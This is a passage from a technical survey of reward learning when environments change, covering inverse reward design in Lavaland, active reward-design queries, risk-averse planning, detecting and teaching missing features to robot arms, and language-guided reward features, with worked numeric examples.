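| 0.2 | Coupled | 0.0570 | 1.02 | 6.3 |
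| 0.4 | Sequential | 0.0554 | 1.60 | 22.6 |
| 0.4 | Coupled | 0.0546 | 0.59 | 2.9 |

Coupling cut the error in state values by about 90% but cut regret by only 1% to 4%, so the two estimators chose treatments almost equally well. At the lowest temperature, differences between the learned and the best policy contributed just 0.016 to the error in state values for either estimator, and nearly all the rest came from wrong values for the treatments the policy chose. If all of a patient's treatments are overvalued by the same amount, the policy still chooses the same one. Coupling would therefore matter more to a hospital that wanted to predict how well a policy would work than to one that only wanted the policy.

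The advantage shrank as the number of expert episodes grew. This fits the theory, because more data leaves a smaller misfit to cancel. Coupling also still did better on the new environment's measures when the distance between the environments rose to 0.31.

The recovered reward remained poor, with a squared error at the lowest temperature of 5.63 for the sequential estimator and 4.76 for the coupled one. A variant that started from the sequential solution and corrected it jointly did about as well as full coupling in the new environment, but its reward error was 18.62. The cause was an error in the value of the anchor action, no treatment. Every reward is measured relative to no treatment, so this error spreads to all the other actions. The squared error in q₁ for no treatment was 489 for the variant and 122 for full coupling, although their average errors over the expert's recordings were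 nearly identical. The expert evidently left patients untreated too rarely for this error to affect the average much.

The experiment doesn't test what happens when the anchor is wrong. Hao and colleagues set the reward for no treatment from the simulator's own outcomes, then scored every policy on the resulting reward. They also assume the expert's temperature is known.

The simulator's outcomes depend on the patient's next state, but the transferred reward depends only on the current state and the treatment, so it still reflects the old rate of recovery with antibiotics even if they work less often in the new environment. With the small shift in the main experiment, the expected outcome of a treatment can change by at most about 0.05 per step. With the larger shift it can change by about 0.31, and a policy could score as nearly optimal on the transferred reward while doing noticeably worse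 for the patients.

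## Lavaland: terrain absent when the reward was written

A reward written by an engineer, rather than inferred from demonstrations, also depends on the environment the engineer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a designer whose robot must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. The designer tries the robot on maps of dirt and grass and adjusts the reward until the robot drives well. None of these maps has lava, so the reward has no penalty for it, and the robot drives straight through lava when it later encounters a map that has some.

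The same gap gives unseen terrain a weight of zero in IRL. As a remedy, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose inverse reward design (IRD), which treats the written reward only as evidence about what the designer wanted on the training maps. The robot works out which other rewards would have produced equally good driving there. On a new map, it plans cautiously wherever those rewards differ.

### The written reward as evidence

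Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the written reward the proxy. Write w̃ for its weights and w for the true weights, which the robot doesn't know. IRD assumes that the designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good driving on the training map, as judged by the true reward:

P(w̃ | w) = exp( β w·φ̃ ) ÷ Z(w).

The vector φ̃ is the robot's average feature totals when it plans with the proxy on the training map, so w·φ̃ is the true reward of that driving. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. At β = 0 the designer writes them at random, and the proxy carries no information about the true reward. The formula is the same as for a soft-optimal expert, except that β replaces one over the temperature and the designer chooses between rewards instead of actions. Z(w) is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over every proxy the designer could have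 written.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp( β w·φ̃ ) ÷ Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, which holds the robot's probabilities before it sees the proxy. The result is the posterior, which holds its probabilities afterwards.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over four dirt cells and the other over two grass cells. Half of the proxies the designer could have written lead to each route, and the designer wrote one that leads to the dirt. Each dirt cell has a reward of −0.1, and β is 5. If the true reward of a grass cell is −0.5, the dirt route is better by 0.6, and the designer had a 95% chance of writing a proxy that leads to it. If the true reward of grass is 0, the grass route is better by 0.4, and that chance was only 12%. A robot that initially considered these two grass rewards equally likely now gives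 −0.5 a probability of 89%.

Neither route crosses lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in every term. Lava weights of −2, 0 and +2 therefore explain the designer's choice equally well, and their probabilities do not change. The posterior shows that the lava weight is unknown, whereas maximum entropy IRL gives a single weight with no indication of this uncertainty.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also models a written reward as a random approximation to the true one, but assumes that, for a given true reward, the approximation is independent of the environment. In IRD, the proxy depends on the training map, and this dependence distinguishes the grass weight, which the designer tested, from the lava weight, which they didn't.

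### Two ways round the normalising constant

Z(w) is usually impossible to compute. There may be infinitely many proxies, and finding φ̃ for each one means solving a planning problem.

One approximation draws a random sample of proxies and plans with each of them once. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation, corrects a slip in the original formula and gives the constant as

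exp( β w·φ(w) ) + Σ exp( β w·φᵢ ).

The φᵢ are the feature totals from the sampled proxies, and φ(w) is the total from planning with the candidate w. Adding the φ(w) term improved the results, probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials and no route scores higher under w than the one planned for it. It also requires solving one more planning problem for every candidate the robot considers.

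The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all possible trips ξ on the training map, raised to the power β. The posterior becomes

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [ exp( w·φ̃ ) ÷ Σ exp( w·φ(ξ) ) ]^β.

The square bracket is the probability that maximum entropy IRL assigns to one demonstration with feature totals φ̃. Raising it to the power β gives the probability of β such demonstrations. The robot therefore plans a route with the proxy on the training map, treats the route as β expert demonstrations, and runs IRL on them, keeping the whole posterior instead of one best-fitting reward. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

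With the two routes above and β = 5, the robot's calculation uses five hypothetical trips over the dirt. These trips are about 11 times as likely under the higher grass cost as under a cost of zero. The exact formula gives a ratio of 8. The lava weight cancels in both calculations.

### The short path and the long path

Suppose the robot has two paths to the target on a new map. The short one crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and the long one crosses eight dirt cells. Each dirt cell gives a reward of −0.1 and the target gives +1. The lava weight is −2, 0 or +2, with equal probability.

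| Lava weight | Short path | Long path |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.3 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| +2 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | −1.3 | 0.2 |

A robot that plans for the average reward over the posterior takes the short path. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this is the same as planning with the average weights, which give lava a weight of zero, so computing the posterior makes no difference. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long path.

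In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell accepted that planning for the average reward is reasonable if an unfamiliar terrain is as likely to be a magic carpet as lava. The case for caution is that the worst surprises are more extreme than the best ones. Hadfield-Menell said that the prior could include this asymmetry, and agreed with the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that extreme values on both sides would not be enough to justify caution. In the example, a robot that plans for the average reward also avoids the terrain once −2 is more than 25 percentage points likelier than +2. Hadfield-Menell sees the advantage of risk aversion as not having to specify exactly how bad the surprises are.

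When the unfamiliar cell is really worth +2, the cautious robot still takes the long path and gives up 2.5 in reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect a robot will eventually have to use its posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

The robot's caution also depends on how many rewards it samples. The prior usually allows a continuous range of weights, so the robot samples rewards from the posterior and uses the worst one. If the lava weight is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the worst of 10 samples averages about −1.5 and the worst of 100 about −2.5. Drawing more samples to make the inference more accurate therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

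### A common reference point

Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the first attempt at cautious planning failed completely and took a long time to diagnose. The posterior leaves other weights undetermined besides lava's. If every trip on the training map ends at the target, the target's weight adds the same amount to all of them and cancels out, just as lava's did. One sampled reward may give the target a weight of 1 while another gives it −4.

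This makes no difference to planning on the average, because it raises or lowers both paths equally, but it can ruin planning on the worst case. Suppose the robot has drawn two samples. In the first, lava is −2 and the target is 1, so the short path is worth −1.3 and the long path 0.2. In the second, lava is +2 and the target is −4, so the short path is worth −2.3 and the long path −4.8. Both paths have their worst case in the second sample, only because its target weight happened to be low. The short path has the better worst case, so the robot drives into the lava.

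The solution is to measure every sampled reward from a common reference point, such as the four-cell dirt route from the training map. That route is worth 0.6 under the first sample and −4.4 under the second. Subtracting these values from each path's reward gives −1.9 and 2.1 for the short path, and −0.4 under both samples for the long one. The short path's worst case is −1.9 and the long path's is −0.4, so the robot takes the long path again.

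The choice of reference point also determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- The starting state. A robot that is unsure of everything else tends to stay where it is.
- The average feature totals from the training map. The robot falls back on driving as it would have driven there.
- The logarithm of the maximum entropy normalising constant. The robot looks for a trip that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every sampled reward.

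The second did best in their preliminary tests, probably because the new maps were similar enough to the training maps for the robot to drive much as before. On less familiar ground, it might do worse than having the robot stay put. The engineer has to make this choice, because it can't be calculated. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that if a robot should behave differently when it doesn't know what to do, someone needs "to say what to do in that case".

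### The worst reward for each cell or for the whole path

The robot can take the worst case in two ways. It can find the single sampled reward that is worst for the whole path, or take the worst sampled reward separately at each step and add up the results.

The per-step method is more conservative than the whole-path method. Suppose the robot has two reward samples, one with lava at −2 and ice at +2, the other with lava at +2 and ice at −2. A path that crosses one cell of each totals zero under both samples, so the whole-path method treats the crossing as harmless. The per-step method counts −2 for each cell, for a total of −4.

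Per-step planning was substantially more robust than whole-path planning in the preliminary tests, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the difference. The whole-path method needs a single sampled reward in which every unfamiliar terrain is bad. If there are three such terrains and each is independently −2, 0 or +2, ten samples include such a reward only 31% of the time. The per-step method needs a bad value for each terrain, but these can come from different samples, and ten samples include one for all three terrains 95% of the time. Per-step planning is also easier to compute because the worst values form an ordinary reward for each state, while the whole-path version is no longer a standard MDP.

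### Four tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava, and compared IRD with a robot that took the proxy literally.

| Test | What the robot measures | Why the proxy fails | Result with IRD |
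|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One indicator per terrain, including lava | No training map tested its lava weight | Avoided lava reliably |
| Disagreeing sensors | Two sets of indicators for dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like a target to the sensor it relies on | Entered lava less often than the literal robot |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell | The designer fitted it to dirt, grass and target only | About as good as with indicators |
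| Classifier features | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier forces lava into a known category | Much worse, as was the literal robot |

The researchers present these results as bar charts without printed values. The scale goes up to 40% of runs for the first two tests and 80% for the other two. They chose the planner for the main experiment by comparing six versions on the first two tests, so the results on those tests are for the best of the six versions.

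In the sensor test, both sensors identified every training cell correctly, so the training maps fix the combined weight on the two target readings but not how it divides between the sensors. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 when the first sensor reads "target" leads to the same driving on those maps as one that uses the second sensor. On the test map, the first sensor might read a lava cell as a target while the second reads it as grass. If grass has a reward of −0.2, that cell is worth 1 under the first proxy and −0.2 under the second. A real target is worth 1 under both. The literal robot may go to the lava if it is closer, while a cautious one heads for the cell that both sensors read as a target.

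This deals with the problem of correlated features without identifying which feature the designer meant. It works only if the sensors give different readings. If both read lava as a target, every candidate reward function assigns it 1, so the robot has no uncertainty about the reward and drives in.

The last two tests removed the lava indicator. Instead, each terrain produced its own distribution of 50-number observations. In the raw-observation test, the researchers took 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target and fitted a linear reward that came close to 0.1 for dirt, −0.2 for grass and 1 for the target. Good driving on the training maps constrains only some combinations of the 50 weights. Because lava's observations differ from those of the other terrains, its reward depends partly on the unconstrained combinations, and the sampled rewards give lava different values. The robot could therefore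 avoid lava even though it had no category for it.

In the classifier test, the software labelled each cell before the proxy reward was applied. A single bad label can attract the robot. If a map has five lava cells and the classifier gives each of them one of its three labels at random, the chance that it labels at least one a target is 87%. IRD also did worse, because the training behaviour now came from a robot that saw only labels. IRD had to find weights on the raw observations that would reproduce that behaviour, and estimate how uncertain those weights were. Finding the weights is hard because labelling is not a linear operation.

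Raw observations help only if the robot's model can express the right reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a linear reward would probably fail if the robot observed each cell's colour as red, green and blue values. The experiments also simulated the designer with a formula whose errors were independent and random, whereas a human designer who forgets lava may well forget other hazards for the same reason.

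### One reward for each map

The simplest way to protect against missing lava is to include it in a training map. Designers then have to write one reward that works on every map, which becomes harder with each map they add. In Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, they instead write a separate reward for each map, and IRD combines them. The posterior is the prior multiplied by one likelihood for each map. A map of dirt and grass and another of dirt and lava can therefore provide evidence about both grass and lava without the designer having to weigh one against the other.

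Hadfield-Menell tested this with 30 people recruited online. They saw the robot's intended route on each of five maps and moved sliders until it took that route. No map had all five terrain types. Writing a separate reward for each map took less time than writing one reward for all five, and it led to lower regret on 100 new maps. On a seven-point scale for speed and ease of use, participants rated the separate method 5.49 and the joint method 2.35. The advantage in regret remained when the researchers also applied IRD to the joint reward. A second study, in which 60 people designed rewards for a simulated robot arm in a home, gave similar results.

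The robots in these studies planned using the average reward under the posterior. That is adequate if the maps together include every terrain, but the posterior for a terrain missing from all five would be the same as its prior, and the robot would again treat that terrain as average.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

The designer's final reward may contain no information about a hazard even when the training environment includes it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys airline tickets. Its user would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. The best choice on the training list of flights is a $7 non-stop flight. The user first writes a reward that counts only price, sees the program pick a $6 flight with a stop, and adds a penalty for stops. The program now picks the right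 flight, so the user considers the reward finished. On the next list, the program buys an overnight flight to save money.

IRD would correctly infer that the user prefers the $7 flight, but this doesn't show what they think of overnight flights. Mindermann and colleagues therefore ask the user to choose between rewards that would lead to inferior flights. One reward leads to an overnight flight for $6 and the other to a daytime flight for $8. The user chooses the second, and the program learns that overnight flights are worth avoiding.

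Repeated small questions can provide far more information than one large one. If the user never makes mistakes, choosing the best of ten rewards has ten possible outcomes, while comparing them two at a time can eventually identify the complete ranking out of 3,628,800 possibilities. The program picks the question whose answer is expected to be most informative. The answer to such a question is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if the true reward were known, so the program avoids choices the user would make almost at random.

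In another kind of question, the program fixes most of the weights and the user sets one or a few of the others. This can be easier than comparing two rewards that differ in many ways.

Mindermann and colleagues simulated the user's answers on two tasks, a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each and a 10 × 10 grid with 20 hot or cold objects to approach or avoid. They asked 20 questions per experiment, then measured regret in 100 new environments. Small sets of options, even randomly chosen ones, led to lower regret than plain IRD after as few as five questions. Large sets did better at first, when the program had yet to learn what good behaviour looked like. Choosing questions for their expected information improved results substantially further.

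The program could also learn a true reward containing hundreds of interactions between features from simpler questions, about plain weighted sums. But if it wrongly assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became nearly certain of its answer and still had high regret. A cautious planner would not help in that case, because the remaining candidate rewards would hardly differ.

Active questions alone do not solve the lava problem, because they all concern behaviour in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer the weight of a feature absent from that environment. The program could learn about overnight flights only because the training list included some.

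### Questions about maps the robot meets later

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) moves the questions to the environments that the robot encounters in use. The robot groups these environments into batches. For each batch, it chooses a question made up of several rewards, and a person picks the best one for each map in the batch. The updated probabilities carry over to the next batch. A robot that encounters lava for the first time can therefore ask about it, and it plans cautiously until it has the answer.

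Liampas tested this on 12 × 12 grids with simulated answers. In the table below, one answer means one question answered for one map.

| Method | Maps and questions | Answers needed for zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Active IRD | One map | Close after about 50, but never quite reached |
| Batches | 4 batches of 5 maps, 5 questions each | 30 |
| Batches | 11 batches of 5 maps, 1 question each | 15 |
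| Batches | 4 batches of 10 maps, 3 questions each | 10 |
| Batches with new features | 6 batches of 5 maps, 2 questions each | About 40 |

Asking a person the same question about several maps reveals more than asking about one, much as Villin and colleagues' choice of where the expert demonstrates does. The comparison uses a way of choosing questions that takes little computation, and Liampas notes that Mindermann and colleagues' more computationally intensive versions perform better.

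In the last row, each batch introduced features that had been zero on every earlier map. The robot reached zero regret within forty answers, which cover only four of the six batches, so it did so before the last new features appeared. This may be because the method keeps a probability for each reward in a fixed set of candidates. If only one candidate fits the weights of the early features, that candidate also supplies the weights of the later ones, even if no one has asked about them. This would not happen with a real designer, whose view of lava doesn't follow from their view of grass, so the result may be a less direct answer to the lava problem than it looks.

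Liampas compared two forms of caution. One takes the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards in each state. The other takes the average reward and subtracts its variance times a coefficient. A coefficient of 1 gave the best balance between high reward and low uncertainty. In the two-path example, the variance of the lava weight is 2.67, so the short path scores 0.7 − 2.67 = −1.97 and the robot takes the long one.

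Unlike the worst-case method, the variance penalty can change the robot's choice when the rewards are rescaled. Dividing every reward by 10 should not affect any decision, but it divides the variance by 100, so the short path then scores 0.07 − 0.027 = 0.043 and the long path 0.02. The robot now drives into the lava, although only the units have changed. A coefficient that works well in one set of experiments may therefore be useless in another.

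Both methods made the robot's actions less uncertain, but it earned much less true reward while learning. In one example it stayed close to its starting point. Liampas calls the general problem "blindness to success": a robot that gives too much weight to certainty may ignore its goal, or even choose an action known to be harmful over a useful one whose reward is uncertain. The loss disappeared at about the point where a robot planning on the average also became optimal. Caution therefore protected the robot from surprises but did not increase its reward, so it is worthwhile only when unfamiliar terrain could do serious harm, as lava would.

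### Larger tasks and other sets of rewards

IRD has to solve planning problems during inference, which limits it to small maps. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid most of this work by learning a distribution over action values first. Deriving a reward from action values takes one step:

reward = value of the action − γ × average value of the best next action.

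Computing action values from a reward requires solving the whole task. Bajgar and colleagues applied their method to grid maps, a lunar lander, simulated motorway driving and two Atari games. They report that it is the first method to learn a distribution over rewards from raw pixels.

Bajgar and colleagues' method learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward, but IRD's second approximation converts a written reward into demonstrations, so the method could in principle be used with either. It can't detect lava without help, though, because training shapes the distribution only where there is data. They therefore recommend adding states the expert never visited, for example from the learner's own practice runs. These states need no demonstrations, but some of them would have to contain lava.

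*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps the worst-case planning but replaces the posterior with a specified correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The engineer supplies this correlation, the proxy and a reference policy, and the method looks for the policy that does best under the worst reward with that correlation. The worst rewards it finds can also help an engineer see which features of the proxy are easiest to exploit.

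This avoids modelling how designers write rewards, but the engineer has to know the correlation in advance. The method also needs meaningful features, since a proxy built from badly chosen ones may hardly correlate with the true reward. IRD needs them too. It can represent uncertainty about the weight on anything the robot measures, but if lava and dirt produce identical readings, every candidate reward gives them the same value and the robot has no reason to slow down.

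## A robot arm that lacks the feature that matters

A robot arm carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, and its planned path passes over a laptop. The owner pushes the arm aside. The robot has the laptop's position, but its reward has features only for effort and for height above the table. No weights on those two features can express that the owner wants the coffee kept away from the laptop. The Lavaland robot at least had observations that distinguished the new terrain.

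Most reward-learning methods would still pick the weights that fit the push best. If the push also happened to lower the cup, the robot would infer that the owner wants it nearer the table. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, try to prevent such mistakes by also estimating whether any weights fit well.

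### Measuring whether any reward fits

Bobu and colleagues assume a soft-optimal person, who chooses a path with probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). The cost is a weighted sum of features, and β is one over the temperature, so a high β means few mistakes. They infer β together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. They keep the weight vector at length 1 because raising β has the same effect on the person's choices as scaling up the weights.

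Suppose the arm can take three paths. Going straight across has a height cost of 3 and an effort cost of 1. Going down first and then across has a height cost of 1 and an effort cost of 2. A detour round the laptop has a height cost and an effort cost of 3 each. The table gives the probability that the person demonstrates each path.

| β | Down first, if only height matters | Detour, if only height matters | Detour, if only effort matters |
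|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Going down first makes sense if the person cares about height, so it supports a high β. The detour supports a low β because no mixture of the two features makes it the best path. If the three values of β start equally likely and only height matters, one detour raises the probability of β = 0.1 from 33% to 74%, and three detours raise it to 96%. At such a low β, the person's choices look almost random, so they hardly change the weights. If β is low for every weighting, the robot can stop and ask for help.

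This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues use a short cut:

β = k ÷ [ 2λ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) ].

Here u is the push, k is its number of components and λ sets how much the person dislikes effort. The vector u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. In an example with k = 2 and λ = 1, the robot's only feature is height. An owner who wants the cup lower pushes 5 units down and 1 sideways. The squared length of this push is 26, and a push with squared length 25 would have changed the height by the same amount, so β is 2/2 = 1. An owner who wants the cup to clear the laptop pushes 5 units sideways and 1 down. The squared length is still 26, but a push with squared length 1 would have produced the same change in height, so β is 2/50 = 0.04.

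The robot converts β into a probability that it has the relevant feature, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. The lower this probability, the less the current push changes the weights.

### Demonstrations and pushes on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for effort, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people avoided the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for every weighting. Combining all 12 demonstrations made a low β even more probable.

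In a separate study, 12 participants pushed the arm during four tasks. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. In each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers compared their method with one that used a fixed β and learned fully from every push.

When the feature was missing, estimating β significantly reduced regret, measured as the gap between the features of the robot's path and those of the desired path. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding them. The method can stop a robot from learning something false, but a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still cannot learn to hold the cup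 upright.

### Teaching a feature by hand

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person teaches the robot the missing feature. When β falls below a threshold, the robot requests "feature traces", movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. For the laptop, the person holds the arm directly above it and then moves the arm away until the distance seems safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

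People find it hard to score positions accurately, but a trace only requires the feature to weaken along the way. A trace of 40 positions gives 780 pairs in which the earlier position should score higher. The researchers fit a small neural network φ to these pairs, using the probability

P(s scores higher than s′) = exp φ(s) ÷ [ exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′) ].

If the network gives the earlier position 0.8 and the later one 0.3, this probability is 0.62. Training raises the probability across the pairs, which spreads the scores along the trace. An occasional wobble in the wrong direction does little harm because the formula allows for mistakes.

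These pairs only compare positions within a single trace, so training also pushes the probability towards 0.5 for every pair of starting points and every pair of end points. This makes all traces start at about the same high score and end at about the same low one. Ten traces of 40 positions give 7,800 ordered pairs but only 90 of these matching pairs. To stop the ordered pairs from outweighing them, the researchers include each matching pair several times and give it ten times the weight.

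The robot then adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero and returns to the push it could not explain:

new weight = old weight − α × (feature total on the pushed path − feature total on the planned path).

Suppose the weights are penalties, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the push reduces the laptop feature's total from 6 to 2. That feature's weight rises from 0 to 2, and the robot plans a new path. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, because people find it easier to correct one thing at a time.

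### How well the traces worked

An expert first taught six features on a real arm. The researchers compared each learned network with the true feature at 10,000 positions, many of them far from any trace. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, a longer version of the study, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) report that four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and distance from the laptop. For the hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, the network learned roughly the right shape but little detail.

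That feature improved when the network received only the nine relevant numbers instead of 27. Networks given both positions and orientations often relied on accidental correlations, so the researchers trained each network on only one of the two. Misleading cues can therefore affect a feature learned from traces just as they affect a learned reward.

In the user study, 12 people with technical backgrounds used a mouse to teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. The features they taught had significantly lower errors than untrained networks, and their errors did not differ significantly from those of expert-taught features, though the researchers still expect novices to do somewhat worse. The participants knew which feature to teach, whereas a real owner would first have to work out what was missing.

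The researchers then used the features to learn rewards. The baseline was maximum entropy IRL with a neural network, trained on an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When only one feature was missing, the baseline also received the features the robot already had.

| Who taught the features | What they taught | Accuracy of the reward compared with IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | One missing feature | Better at every amount of data tested |
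| Novices in the simulator | One missing feature | Better |
| Expert | Every feature | Better overall, though IRL also learned the simplest reward well |
| Novices in the simulator | Every feature | No reliable advantage |

In the last row, errors in several features probably add up. Bobu and colleagues also point out that the baseline used expert demonstrations from a real arm, while the novices had to move a simulated one with a mouse. In both novice tests, an expert supplied the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights, so no novice taught the whole reward.

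### A missing feature or a clumsy person

A low β may only mean that the person was clumsy. In the push example, an owner who wanted the cup slightly lower but slipped sideways would produce the same β of 0.04 as one who was avoiding the laptop.

The opposite mistake also happens. Bobu and colleagues had people use a different starting position while keeping the cup away from their bodies. Some of the paths also stayed clear of the laptop, and from those the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Adding features makes this mistake more likely, because some combination of them may then explain almost any single demonstration.

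More demonstrations can help. When the task was to keep a cup close to the table, the robot's formula rated lowering it immediately as the best path, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy. The robot learned the right weights, with a reasonably high β, when it used all 12 demonstrations together. The demonstrations also have to be varied, because repeating the paths that avoided both the body and the laptop would only have made the robot more confident in the wrong explanation.

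Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in such a model can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. In the paper's experiments, the reward error fell consistently as the model came closer to how people behave, so better models of people should also make it possible to detect missing features more reliably.

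*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares the demonstrations with each other. A feature varies little between demonstrations if people control it carefully, and widely if they neglect it, perhaps because it is physically difficult to control. It also varies widely if the person doesn't care about it, so the robot needs to ask. It tells the person in plain language which features it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations that concentrate on them. This recovered the reward significantly better than random requests did.

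*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of diagnosis to direct people's attention when they compare possible behaviours. Both methods require the relevant feature to be on the robot's list already, so they help with clumsy demonstrations but not with a missing feature. But if the robot's features still could not account for carefully targeted demonstrations, a missing feature would become the more likely explanation.

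### Features from spoken-style instructions

An owner could also tell the robot what matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) combines demonstrations with short instructions. Its robot represents each moment as 19 numbers covering the gripper, the table, a laptop and a person. Given "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the numbers for the gripper and the laptop as relevant. During training, the method adds noise to each of the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the reward.

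Deleting the numbers that the language model marked as irrelevant worked poorly, because the model sometimes marked a relevant number and the reward network then couldn't use it. If the instruction is only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. In a test with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right meaning 76.4% of the time.

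The main tests used new arrangements of the same objects. Masked IRL was up to 15% better than an earlier language-based method at judging which of two paths a person would prefer, and the earlier method needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match it. On a real arm, with preferences absent from training, Masked IRL reduced regret by 44.8% using the language model's relevance marks and by 59.4% using perfect marks supplied by the researchers, so the language model's mistakes noticeably reduced the benefit.

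Masked IRL selects from measurements the robot already uses. *GIFT* (2026) handles new objects by using a language model to infer the intention behind the demonstrations. If the intention is to protect electronics, for example, a reward learned from demonstrations with a laptop can also apply to a phone. In four tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT predicted preferences better than matching objects by appearance or description. But the language model sometimes infers an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and the method cannot reliably detect when an inference is uncertain.

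*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which can create a missing feature. When a user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model writes code for a laptop feature, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes features that no longer seem relevant. The robot then learns the feature weights from demonstrations. The table gives scores from small grid worlds, with 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst.

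| What was wrong with the features | Add only | Remove only | One general request to the language model | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One was missing | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| One was too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| One was irrelevant | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

In a simulated arm task, the researchers changed the objects on the table after each of five corrections. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated. Twelve people then typed their own corrections to a simulated arm and rated FLEX significantly better than the add-only method at understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned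 the right reward by the end of each sequence.

These tests suit a language model because the researchers chose preferences that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. They acknowledge that FLEX breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. One scene includes a wooden bowl that the robot is supposed to ignore. If the bowl were an heirloom that the owner valued more than the phone, a few feature traces might teach the robot more reliably than a language model's prediction of what people usually want.

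## Robots trained on demonstrations in unfamiliar homes

Companies that build household robots mostly use imitation, and they prepare for new environments by collecting demonstrations in many places. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, reports one of the best documented tests of this approach. The model controls wheeled, two-armed robots and was tested in homes that contributed no training data.

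### How π0.5 works

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It works in two steps:

1. From the images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "clean the bedroom", it writes a short subtask, such as "pick up the pillow".
2. From the images, the joint positions and the subtask, it produces the next second of movement as 50 commands.

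In symbols,

π(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ′) × π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ),

where o is what the robot observes, ℓ is the instruction, ℓ′ is the subtask and a is the movement. Training raises the probability of the movements and subtasks in the recordings. This is behaviour cloning on a large scale, so the robot has no learned reward to take into a new home.

The two factors can be trained on different data. A picture labeled "pick up the pillow" provides training data for choosing subtasks without any robot movement, and data from an arm bolted to a table can be used to train a wheeled robot to grasp a plate. In tests, the robot scored higher when the model chose the subtasks than when a human expert did.

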